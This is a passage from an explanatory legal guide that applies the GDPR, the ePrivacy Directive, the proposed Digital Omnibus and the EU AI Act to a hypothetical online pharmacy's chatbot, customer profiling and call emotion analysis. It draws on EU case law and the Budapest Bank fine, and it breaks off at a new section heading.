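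The most useful survey for the pharmacy would describe its actual practice to a representative sample of its customers, including those who avoid the chat window. The pharmacy could tell them that a customer asks whether a syrup is safe with a diabetes drug and is emailed a discount on test strips a minute later. It should then ask separately whether they would have expected the email and whether they would accept it, and repeat both questions for a case in which the customer was shopping for someone else.

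## When the GDPR allows the processing

Even if most customers accepted the discount email, the pharmacy would still need a legal ground for what it did with Nadine Roth's data. To find one, it has to answer several questions in the right order. If the data are not personal, for instance, the GDPR does not apply and the pharmacy can skip most of the later questions.

### Whether the data are personal

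Nadine's account and chat messages include her name, so they are personal data. Her clicks before she signed in are labelled only with a number. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a company should consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost and time involved. The pharmacy can identify Nadine easily, because it attaches the clicks to her account as soon as she signs in.

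The diabetes label is personal data even though it is wrong. In Nowak (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts. The GDPR also protects Nadine's father if the new delivery address identifies him.

Suppose the pharmacy replaces names with codes before sending baskets to an outside analyst, and keeps the list of codes to itself. This is pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifiers so that a person can be recognised only with separately kept information. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in EDPS v SRB (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, but had not told the commenters that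 Deloitte would receive them.

The Court held that the comments remained personal data for the board, which could look up the codes. Whether they were also personal data for Deloitte depended on whether it had a realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. In either case, the board should have mentioned Deloitte, because its duty to disclose the recipients of people's data depended on its own position when it collected the comments. The ruling interpreted a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

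The GDPR therefore still applies to the pharmacy even if it uses codes, but it might not apply to an analyst who receives only coded baskets. A company that receives whole prompts is less likely to fall outside the GDPR, because Nadine's chat could mention her father's street or her doctor, and replacing the name field does not remove these details. Embeddings of her messages carry a similar risk if the recipient can turn them back into text. The data protection authorities' joint guidelines on pseudonymisation should help companies decide when the GDPR covers coded data, but according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the authorities were still revising a January 2025 draft early in 2026.

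### Whether a trained model is personal data

If the pharmacy fine-tunes a model on old chats and then deletes the chats, the GDPR may still apply to the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that somebody could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through prompts, even by accident. Authorities must assess this case by case, considering the means people are reasonably likely to use.

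The Danish and Hamburg authorities had taken a more permissive view. They argued that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025). The Danish authority compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions about a group but no longer describes the individuals in it.

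Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of information is irrelevant. A photograph saved as a JPEG file is personal data even though nobody could recognise the person from its code, and they see no reason to treat a model's weights differently if prompts can recover the data. This is a good answer to the claim that models never contain personal data, but it is a weaker argument about any particular model, because a JPEG file reliably reproduces the picture while a model reproduces only some of its training text. They cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10% of their training data word for word.

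In hospital experiments by Szep and colleagues, fine-tuned models learned some patients' names, so the pharmacy would have to test its own model. It could argue more strongly that the model is anonymous if the model could output only one of thirty labels and nobody outside the company could reach the weights. CNIL's *AI* (2025), a notice on France's recommendations for AI developers, suggests robust filters in the software around a model as one way to keep its use outside the GDPR. Such filters can stop a chatbot from repeating a customer's name, but they don't protect against somebody who copies the model without them.

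If the model is personal data, storing it, sharing it or training it further counts as processing and needs a legal basis. Under the EDPB's opinion, even a company that only rents a model should make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

### Whether the shop may capture the events

Capturing the data also falls under a second law, the ePrivacy Directive. Article 5(3) requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information from it. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal, so replacing Nadine's name with a code does not avoid it. Consent is unnecessary only when the storage or access serves solely to transmit a communication, or when it is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested.

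A cookie that keeps the cough syrup in Nadine's basket meets the second exception because she asked for a basket. The shop needs her consent for code that reports how long she looked at glucose meters, because the code serves the shop's analysis and the EDPB's guidelines on Article 5(3) treat making a browser send back such information as access to the device. The shop doesn't need this consent for her chat message, which she sends herself to get an answer, but it does for a session replay script that copies the chat window.

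The CNIL published a draft recommendation on session replay on 25 February 2026, addressed to vendors and the sites that use their tools. It covers the wording of consent requests, the use of consent banners, and data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a purpose requires. For example, a site that wants to find out why customers abandon the delivery page rarely needs to record the address they type there. The consultation closed on 22 April, after which the CNIL planned to adopt a final version. It is unclear whether it has done so, so companies should treat the published text as a draft. The duty to obtain consent comes from the directive and applies regardless of the recommendation.

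The banner must also make clear who will use the data. DataAgenda's *Newsbox Datenschutz* (2026) describes a pending case about the French broadcaster Canal+, which sent electronic advertising to about 3.9 million people. Their internet providers had obtained consent to share contact details with "partners". On 17 September 2026, Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that this consent was too vague for Canal+ to rely on, because people must be able to identify the company that will use their data. The Court need not follow his advice, but if it does, consent from a pharmacy banner that mentions only "partners" would not allow a replay vendor to use recordings for its own purposes.

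### Which legal basis applies

Consent under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers access to the device. Article 6 of the GDPR also requires a legal basis for each use of the personal data. Of the six it lists, a shop will mostly rely on consent, contract or legitimate interest.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the customer must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. Nadine's profile records that she accepts email offers. This permits the shop to send her offers, but it does not show that she agreed to let the shop choose them by using a model to guess at her health.

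The contract basis covers processing necessary to perform a contract with the customer, or to take steps she has requested before making one. It covers the delivery address and probably the answer about the syrup. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice interpreted "necessary" strictly, requiring the processing to be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract. Germany's competition authority had prohibited Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps without their consent. Meta argued that personalisation was part of the service it had promised, but the Court doubted that personalised content was indispensable to a social network. A pharmacy can sell cough syrup without predicting whether the buyer will leave for a competitor, so the contract basis is unlikely to cover that prediction.

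Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if the company passes a test with three steps:

1. It must pursue a legitimate interest, which it has to state to the customer when it collects the data.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, meaning that the company could not reasonably achieve the same result with less intrusion.
3. The customer's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest, taking into account what she could reasonably expect.

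The discount email passes the first step fairly easily, because the GDPR's recitals accept that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest. The second step is harder to pass, because the shop could email the same discount to everyone who leaves a full basket, without using a diabetes label. In the third step, the shop would have to show that Nadine could expect a question about drug safety to influence its advertising.

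In the Meta case, the Court held that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without consent. A shop that recommends toothpaste to someone who bought a toothbrush has a stronger argument than Meta did, because it uses only its own records and the customer can easily guess why she sees the offer. The argument gets weaker as the shop adds data from other companies or deduces things the customer never mentioned.

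Processing with a language model can pass the test. Opinion 28/2024 gives a conversational agent that assists users as an example of an interest that can be legitimate. But the company has to carry out the balancing properly. Hungary's regulator found that Budapest Bank had not done so before using software to detect callers' emotions.

### Whether a new use fits the original purpose

Under Article 5(1)(b), a company may collect personal data only for specified and explicit purposes and may not later process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A general statement such as "to improve our services" would specify very little. If the company wants to use the data for a new purpose that neither the customer's consent nor a suitable law covers, Article 6(4) requires it to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the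 data, the consequences for the customer, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The table applies these factors to Nadine's question about metformin, assuming that the pharmacy collected it only to answer her.

| New use of the question | Main considerations | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how many customers ask about metformin | The GDPR favours statistical uses, and a total has no effect on Nadine | Yes, if nobody uses the counts for decisions about individuals |
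| Checking the chatbot's answers for mistakes | Closely linked to the safety advice she wanted | Probably, with her name removed and few people given access |
| Training the next chatbot | Linked to customer service, but the model may memorise her words | Uncertain |
| Choosing her discounts | She asked about safety and the shop uses the answer to sell | Probably not |

If the pharmacy told customers about the discounts in its privacy notice from the start, the discounts would not be a new use of their data. They would still need a legal basis, though, and a sentence in a long notice does little to change what customers expect. A safeguard can also help one use more than another. Pseudonymisation makes the training data less dangerous, but it can't help with Nadine's discounts because the pharmacy has to know who she is to send them.

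### Deduced and volunteered health data

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless one of its own exceptions applies. Special category data include data that reveal a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent, but not legitimate interest or an ordinary contract. If the diabetes label falls under Article 9, the balancing test described above cannot justify it.

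The case law makes it hard to argue that a deduction falls outside the article. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials and others in publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online. A reader can deduce a person's sexual orientation from that name. The Court of Justice held that publishing data that indirectly reveal such a fact counts as processing special category data.

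A spouse's name supports a much more reliable inference than cough syrup in a basket, but in the Meta case the Court said that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In Lindenapotheke (2024), a case about a German pharmacy that sold through Amazon, it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even without a prescription, and even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. The Court added that an order for somebody else can reveal that person's health, for example if the customer mentions a family member or has the medicine sent to another address.

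Nadine's case is close to this but not identical, because glucose test strips are not medicines and she did not complete her order. By writing "Probable condition: type 2 diabetes" in her customer profile, the shop made the deduction itself and recorded it as a fact about her health. Once it has done so, there is little force in the otherwise sensible objection that almost any purchase can reveal something about health, and that a supermarket could hardly operate if every sale of sugar-free biscuits required explicit consent.

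Customers also volunteer sensitive information. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, relied on this in a case about its chatbot My AI, which is built on ChatGPT and open to users from the age of 13. Cologne's regional court (Landgericht Köln) decided the case, brought by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, in *33 O 120/24* (2026). Before they could first use the chatbot, users had to confirm a notice saying that it could use what they entered to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including advertisements.

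de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), an analysis on a German data protection blog, sets out the arguments. Snap said that it did not intend to collect sensitive data, advised users not to share any, and showed only advertisements that fitted the context. If users shared such data anyway, they were forcing it on the company. But Snap also stated that it used the text of their requests to decide which advertisements appeared in the chat.

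The court ruled against Snap on 17 September 2026. It found nothing in the wording of Article 9, or in the case law of the Court of Justice, that makes the prohibition depend on a company's intent. My AI greeted new users by inviting all kinds of questions, but the advice against sharing sensitive information was on a subpage most of them would never read. Snap did not claim explicit consent. The court also held that Article 9 took precedence over the legal bases in Article 6, even where the chatbot collected sensitive and ordinary data together.

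The court found, as an alternative ground, that Snap would also have failed under Article 6. Pressing "ok" on the notice was not consent. Snap could not rely on legitimate interest because it had not told users what its interests were when it collected their data. The court also doubted that the balance of interests would favour Snap, given how young many users were. The order prohibits Snap from using the chatbot data for advertising in this way, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation.

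The judgment comes from a court of first instance and was not yet final when Hesse (2026) reported on it in *Landgericht Köln* on 16 October. The court's doubts about balancing apply less to a shop whose customers are mostly adults, but its reasoning on Article 9 applies more strongly to the pharmacy than to Snap, because customers naturally tell a pharmacy's chatbot about their medicines. As de lege data points out, any free-text box can bring in such data, including an ordinary contact form.

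Article 9 has an exception for health care provided under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy. This could cover the pharmacy chatbot's answer about metformin if a pharmacist is responsible for the chatbot, but it is less clear that a chatbot run by the marketing department would qualify. The exception does not cover discounts. For other companies, *Art. 9 DSGVO und KI-Chatbots*, by the law firm Löffel Abrar, recommends technical and organisational measures to limit what happens to sensitive data that customers send unasked. A shop could, for example, keep chats out of customer profiles and advertising systems. It would then have far less to justify than a shop that adds every message to the profile and sorts out the sensitive ones later.

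Nadine could give explicit consent to a label about herself, but the shop would need her father's own consent to record that he probably has diabetes.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council's text differs considerably from the Commission's proposal. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 179-page text, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains its provisions on AI.

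| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data would not be personal for one company merely because another could identify the person | Keeps the present definition and adds an article on pseudonymisation |
| AI | Names legitimate interest as a basis | Also names legitimate interest, for both developing and operating AI |
| Cookie rules | Move into the GDPR, with a duty to respect choices set in the browser | Stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with no such duty |
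| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |

The Council's article on pseudonymisation largely follows EDPS v SRB. Coded data would not be personal for an outside recipient that cannot identify the people, but would become personal again if that recipient passed the data to somebody who can. A processor would remain under the GDPR in every case, so a model provider that works only on the pharmacy's instructions would still be covered even if it received codes instead of names.

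Data protection authorities had opposed the Commission's narrower definition. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council keeps the old wording and adds a separate article, which only partly meets that objection because some coded data would still fall outside the GDPR for some recipients. This is already largely the case after the SRB ruling.

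A new Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Special category data could remain in a training set only if they were there incidentally. A company that discovered them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This exception would not cover the pharmacy's diabetes label, because that label is not incidental training data.

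The Council presents the package as a way to make compliance cheaper. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, whose government chaired the talks, said it would also "boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports. There is also a reasonable legal argument for the AI article. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, Cornelißen notes, but its use for training is disputed, and an explicit rule would give them more certainty.

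The privacy group noyb considers the article a gift to large technology companies. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that any processing "in the context of AI" would become lawful by default, including the use of decades-old chats and data about people who never dealt with an AI company. It also dismisses the safeguards the Council mentions, such as the right to object, because the GDPR already contains them.

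noyb is right that repeating existing duties adds little protection. Its claim that the processing would be automatically lawful goes further than Cornelißen's account of the text, in which a company would still have to weigh its interest against the person's under Article 6. The article would nevertheless make the company's side of the argument easier. A shop could point to a law that names operating AI as a legitimate purpose, and the dispute would move to necessity and balancing, where a customer has to contest judgements that the company made in private.

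The cookie changes would matter sooner for an ordinary shop. The Council lists six purposes that would need no consent. One is a website's measurement of its own audience, if the results are anonymous and aggregated and the site does not share them, combine them with outside data or use them for anything else. A contractor could do this for the site. The pharmacy could then count visits to its glucose-meter pages without a banner, but it would still need consent for session replay and for adding Nadine's visit to her profile. Ad measurement would be exempt only for ads that match the page being viewed. Rijo (2026) specifies in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* that this excludes profiling and data from past visits.

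None of this is law. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected in February 2027. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, but noyb lists Germany among the text's supporters. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org's article collection on the package, still covered it as a proposal. The Council's version would give member states 24 months after the final law takes effect to write the new cookie rules into national law.

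## What the GDPR requires once the system is running

Even with a legal basis for processing Nadine Roth's data, the pharmacy has duties towards her for as long as it holds that data. The GDPR gives companies a month to answer most customer requests, but a system that responds in seconds may have used a wrong label many times by then. The pharmacy therefore has to do much of the compliance work before a request arrives, in the software that builds each prompt.

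### What the shop must tell customers, and when

Under Article 13, a company that collects data from a customer must tell her at that moment who it is, why it wants the data, which legal basis it relies on, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. It must also tell her if it plans to send the data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For Nadine, that moment comes when she opens the shop at 18:40, when she opens the chat window and when the support line answers. One full privacy notice can cover all three occasions, but she should get a short version each time. On the phone, a recorded message can warn her before she speaks that software will transcribe the call and score her mood.

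The diabetes label falls under a different article, Article 14, which covers data that did not come from the customer, because Nadine never supplied it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice judgment about credit scoring, confirms that Article 14 also covers data a company generates itself. The company has up to a month to give notice, but if it uses the data to contact the customer, it must inform her by the first message at the latest. Unless an earlier notice had explained that the shop guesses at illnesses from searches and purchases, the discount email had to do so. A general phrase such as "personalised offers" would not tell her that the shop holds health data about her.

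Her father is also entitled to a notice if the shop records his address and probable illness, unless informing him would take disproportionate effort. A letter to him would reveal what his daughter said on the phone. The shop can avoid this problem by using his address for the delivery and recording nothing about his health.

### Which parts of a profile belong in a prompt

Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The pharmacy has to apply this to each prompt, so having a good reason to hold a profile does not justify sending all of it to the model. To answer a question about whether the syrup is safe with metformin, the model needs the question and the leaflet. It may also need a list of Nadine's other medicines, since leaving one out could lead to dangerous advice. It does not need her name, the time she spent on the delivery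 page or her risk of leaving for a competitor.

The instruction to "offer one relevant product" makes data minimisation harder, because it adds a sales purpose to a safety question, and almost any fact about a customer can help sell her something. The shop could use one prompt to answer the question and a separate one that excludes the chat to choose offers.

Barberá recommends that companies restrict retrieval to approved records, such as a filtered version of the customer database. An agent that chooses its own records also needs limits in each tool it can use.

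Article 5 also prohibits keeping identifiable data for longer than the purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. The pharmacy has to choose a period for each copy of the data and be able to justify it. It might keep chats for a few weeks in case a customer complains about the advice. A few days may be enough for the assembled prompts, which contain more personal data and mainly help engineers find faults. Keeping everything for two years would be hard to justify and would make a breach like the one at Sears Home Services worse.

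### Access, correction and objection

Nadine can discover the diabetes label by requesting a copy of her data under Article 15, which covers what the shop has deduced as well as what she typed. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU treated access as the way for a customer to obtain the credit profile a company had drawn up about her. It also noted that people need access to use their rights to correction, erasure and objection.

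A label that existed only inside a prompt may be gone by the time a customer asks about it. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), written for a separate treaty, Convention 108+, warn that missing data traces can limit people's ability to exercise their data protection rights. Keeping every prompt would help but would conflict with the GDPR's storage limit, and the regulation's recitals advise against keeping data only to answer possible requests. A reasonable compromise is to store any label that affects how the shop treats a customer, along with its date and the events behind it, and to delete all three together.

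Under Article 16, a deduction is harder to correct than an address. The shop could argue that it recorded only a probability of 0.81, which can be correct even if Nadine does not have diabetes. But in Nowak, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and the shop uses this label to treat Nadine as a person with diabetes. Under Article 18, she can also require the shop to stop using the label while it checks whether the label is accurate.

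The shop should delete the label rather than replace it with "buys test strips for her diabetic father", which would put his health data into her profile. If the software recalculates labels from the event stream, the shop must also store an instruction to block the deleted label, or the same clicks will produce it again on her next visit.

Article 21 gives Nadine an absolute right to object to direct marketing. She does not need a reason, and the shop may not weigh her objection against its own interests. Once she objects, the shop must stop the marketing and any profiling that serves it. If a customer objects to other processing based on legitimate interest, the company can continue if it has compelling grounds that override the customer's interests. According to Cornelißen, the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would extend the right to object to all processing for AI, whatever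 its legal basis, and make it easier to refuse excessive access requests.

An unsubscribe link in an email covers only part of this right. Nadine's objection also applies to the diabetes label and the leaving-risk score wherever the shop uses them to choose offers, and probably to the chatbot's instruction to offer her a product. If only the email software records her objection, the chatbot will keep advertising to her, so the shop has to check for objections each time it builds a prompt.

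### One erasure request, copy by copy

Suppose Nadine asks the pharmacy six months later to delete everything about her visit, and it has since fine-tuned a chatbot on its old chats. Under Article 17, she can demand erasure if the pharmacy no longer needs the data, if it processed the data unlawfully, or if she has objected to its use for marketing. The pharmacy may keep what another law requires, such as invoices for her earlier orders. It must tell everyone who received the data from it about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It has one month to answer her, with up to two more for complex requests.

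Barberá warns that data can survive a deletion request in logs, backups and other companies' systems. The table follows Nadine's request through the copies.

| Copy | What the shop should do | Where the request can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer profile | Delete the events, chat and labels | Software rebuilds the labels from events stored elsewhere |
| Event stream | Send a deletion to every system that subscribes | A forgotten system keeps its copy |
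| Session replay | Tell the vendor to delete the recording | The vendor files recordings by visit and cannot find hers |
| Phone call | Delete the recording, transcript and summary | Another system has already received the summary |
| Embeddings | Delete all those made from her texts | They carry no customer number |
| Chat and prompt logs | Search for her account and delete the entries | Engineers have copied some entries to investigate a fault |
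| Model provider | Delete stored conversations and check that the abuse logs have expired | Nobody deletes the conversations, or a law requires the provider to keep its logs |
| Backups | Delete her data or let the backup expire | Restoring an old backup brings her data back |
| Fine-tuned model | Retrain it without her chat, or show that it is anonymous | Deleting the chat does not change the model's weights |

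Better record-keeping would prevent most of these failures. If every embedding, recording and log entry carries an account number, the shop can find and delete Nadine's. The number also makes a stolen copy easier to link to her, so the shop should store the list that connects numbers to names separately.

Nadine's chat is harder to delete from the fine-tuned model because the model contains no separate entry for it. Training the model on newer material may only hide what it has memorised, as the experiment with Enron email addresses showed. Retraining from the original model without her chat would remove its influence, but doing so for every request would be expensive. The shop could retrain at fixed intervals and filter her details from the output in the meantime, but whether this satisfies Article 17 is unsettled. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lists deletion of the model among the measures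 an authority can order after unlawful training, but does not specify when a single customer's request requires retraining.

If the model is anonymous, Nadine has no right to have it changed, so the shop needs evidence of whether it is anonymous. CNIL (2025) announced PANAME, a project with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners to build software that tests whether a model processes personal data.

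The shop should still keep Nadine's email address on a do-not-contact list. Otherwise, it could not recognise her if a marketing partner sent it a file that included her address.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 prohibits companies from making decisions about people based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The prohibition applies even if the person does not invoke it.

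In SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023) considered what happens when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

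The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse loans "in almost all cases". If the Court had ruled for SCHUFA, the agency would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome rested on this factual finding. The Court set no percentage, so a score that employees often overrule might not count as a decision. If the pharmacy requires an employee to approve each automated refusal, it should therefore record how often the employee disagrees with the software.

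Article 22 usually doesn't cover choosing an advertisement, because the choice rarely has a significant effect. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took this view of typical targeted advertising, but not necessarily of advertising that exploits a known vulnerability, such as high-interest loans advertised to people in financial difficulty. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to fully automated uses of a score.

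| Use of the score | Effect on the customer | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a discount to email | She sees a different offer | Usually not |
| Deciding which employee answers her call | She may wait longer | Usually not |
| Raising the price of a medicine beyond her means | She cannot buy it | Probably |
| Refusing to let her pay by invoice after delivery | She has to pay in advance | Possibly, depending on how much she needs the credit |
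| Refusing a loan | She cannot borrow from that lender | Yes |

Nadine's discount email may still be unlawful under the rules on health data. If the shop used the diabetes label in a decision that Article 22 covers, it would face a further restriction. Such a decision may use special category data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

Where the contract or consent exception applies, the company must let the customer give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The company can still answer instantly. For example, the pharmacy's software could immediately refuse payment by invoice and offer a review by an employee with the power to reverse the refusal.

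### What explanation the company owes

A person affected by such a decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and its information suggested that she was creditworthy, despite the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court concluded that she needed the formula, her value for each factor and, to check the result, a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers.

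The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, but the company must explain the system even if it is complex. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

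Language models make this duty harder to meet. The pharmacy could ask its model why it gave Nadine a poor credit score, but the answer would be new text that may not describe what determined the score. A better test would be to remove two late payments from the prompt, run it again and compare the scores, repeating both versions several times because the output can vary. The pharmacy can do this after a complaint only if it has kept the prompt and can still run the same version of the model. It therefore has a reason to keep prompts used for Article 22 decisions longer than those from ordinary chats.

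### Processors, reuse and transfers abroad

The pharmacy remains responsible when other companies process the data for it. Article 28 requires a contract that binds each processor to the pharmacy's documented instructions. The processor must keep the data secure, allow audits, help with customers' requests, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Before signing, the pharmacy should check whether a model provider can delete one customer's conversations. If the provider can't, the pharmacy will be unable to complete a request like Nadine's.

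The pharmacy needs a separate legal basis for giving chats to a provider that uses them to improve its own models. For chats about medicines, it would probably need explicit consent. If the provider lets the pharmacy turn off this reuse, that is much simpler than obtaining consent.

Data may leave the European Economic Area (EEA) only if they remain protected. The European Commission can decide that a country's protection is adequate. For the United States, its decision covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. For other recipients, companies often use standard contractual clauses issued by the Commission, and must assess whether local law would undermine those clauses. These rules can apply even if the chats are stored in Germany, because access from outside the EEA can also be a transfer.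 If a moderator in the Philippines opens Nadine's flagged chat, the safeguards must cover that access.

### How an impact assessment scores risks

Under Article 35, a company must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any data processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. This specifically includes large-scale processing of health data, so a large online pharmacy would need an assessment. In the assessment, the company has to describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and plan measures against them. If the risk would remain high despite the measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

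Barberá demonstrates the scoring with the kitchen-equipment chatbot. An imagined team identifies eight risks, including a data breach, unlawful reuse, unlimited storage and unlawful transfers. It scores each risk from 1 to 4 on seven criteria for probability and averages the scores. The averages range from 2.0 to 2.28, and all count as "low".

Severity has eleven criteria, but the severity level is the highest score on any of seven selected ones. All eight risks score 3 on the first criterion, so their severity is "significant". A grid then rates a risk with low probability and significant severity as "high".

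The scores are invented, so they are not evidence about real chatbots, but they show how much the scoring rules matter. The average severity scores range from 1.81 to 2.27, so using averages would rate severity as "limited" and every risk as "medium" from the start. Using the highest score is defensible, since a serious harm does not become milder because other criteria score low. However, it gives all eight risks the same rating, which does not help the team decide which to address first.

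The team then plans measures such as encryption, access controls and limits on storage. These lower severity to "limited" and the overall risk to "medium", which is still not acceptable in the example. Barberá suggests further measures, but also allows a company to document why it will tolerate the remaining risk. The Council of Europe draft emphasises that completing an assessment does not legitimise the processing, and that the right conclusion may be not to start it.

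The hypothetical company also accepts datasets with an error rate of up to 5%. This would be a poor standard for inferred labels, because the hypothetical pregnancy model nearly met it even though most of the customers it flagged were not pregnant. The pharmacy should set a separate limit on the share of labelled customers whose label is wrong.

### What the AI Act adds for chatbots and emotion recognition

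The EU's AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover the Act's Article 50 duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial.

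The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The rules therefore cover software that judges Nadine's mood from her voice, but not software that uses only the words in a transcript. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that keystrokes can count as biometric data, so the rules could also cover a session replay tool that infers frustration from the way she types.

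The AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban protects workers but not call-centre customers. Under the Act, the pharmacy could therefore analyse Nadine's voice for emotion, but not the voice of the employee she is speaking to. It must tell her that it uses emotion recognition. The Act also classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, but the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to systems in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

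## What European regulators found in real cases

Several years before the AI Act, Budapest Bank used software to judge callers' moods from their voices. The Hungarian data protection authority's decision against the bank is a close precedent for what the pharmacy does on its support line.

### Budapest Bank's list of angry callers

The bank recorded every customer-service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated how each customer had felt. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back. This account comes from the Hungarian authority's summary, reproduced in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the software also measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone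 of speech. The authority examined the period from May 2018 to September 2021.

The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data. The authority rejected this because each recording had a number linking it to the customer, and employees could replay the call for 45 days. The bank admitted it had not told callers about the analysis, and said doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long.

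The bank's privacy notice covered quality assurance and complaint prevention but contained nothing of substance about voice analysis, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. The bank relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and working more efficiently. It weighed these two aims together, although they involved different uses of the recordings, and never properly examined whether the analysis was proportionate. It rated the processing as high-risk in its impact assessment but proposed no real measures to reduce the risk.

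Customers formally had a right to object, but the system had no technical way to exclude anyone. The bank knew this when it planned the analysis, so the authority also found a breach of the duty to build data protection into the design. Because the bank called people back to keep them as customers, the authority treated the analysis as marketing, to which customers have an absolute right to object.

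The most debatable finding is that the bank made automated decisions. The bank said in its assessment that it made none, but the authority held that a ranking counted as one even if it only influenced employees. Lewis Silkin questions this because Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The published summary does not list Article 22 among the provisions the bank breached. Under the later SCHUFA judgment, a court would consider how closely the employees followed the ranking.

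On 8 February 2022, the authority fined the bank 250 million forints (between €650,000 and €700,000 in the three accounts). It also ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could make the processing lawful.

### If a language model did the work during the call

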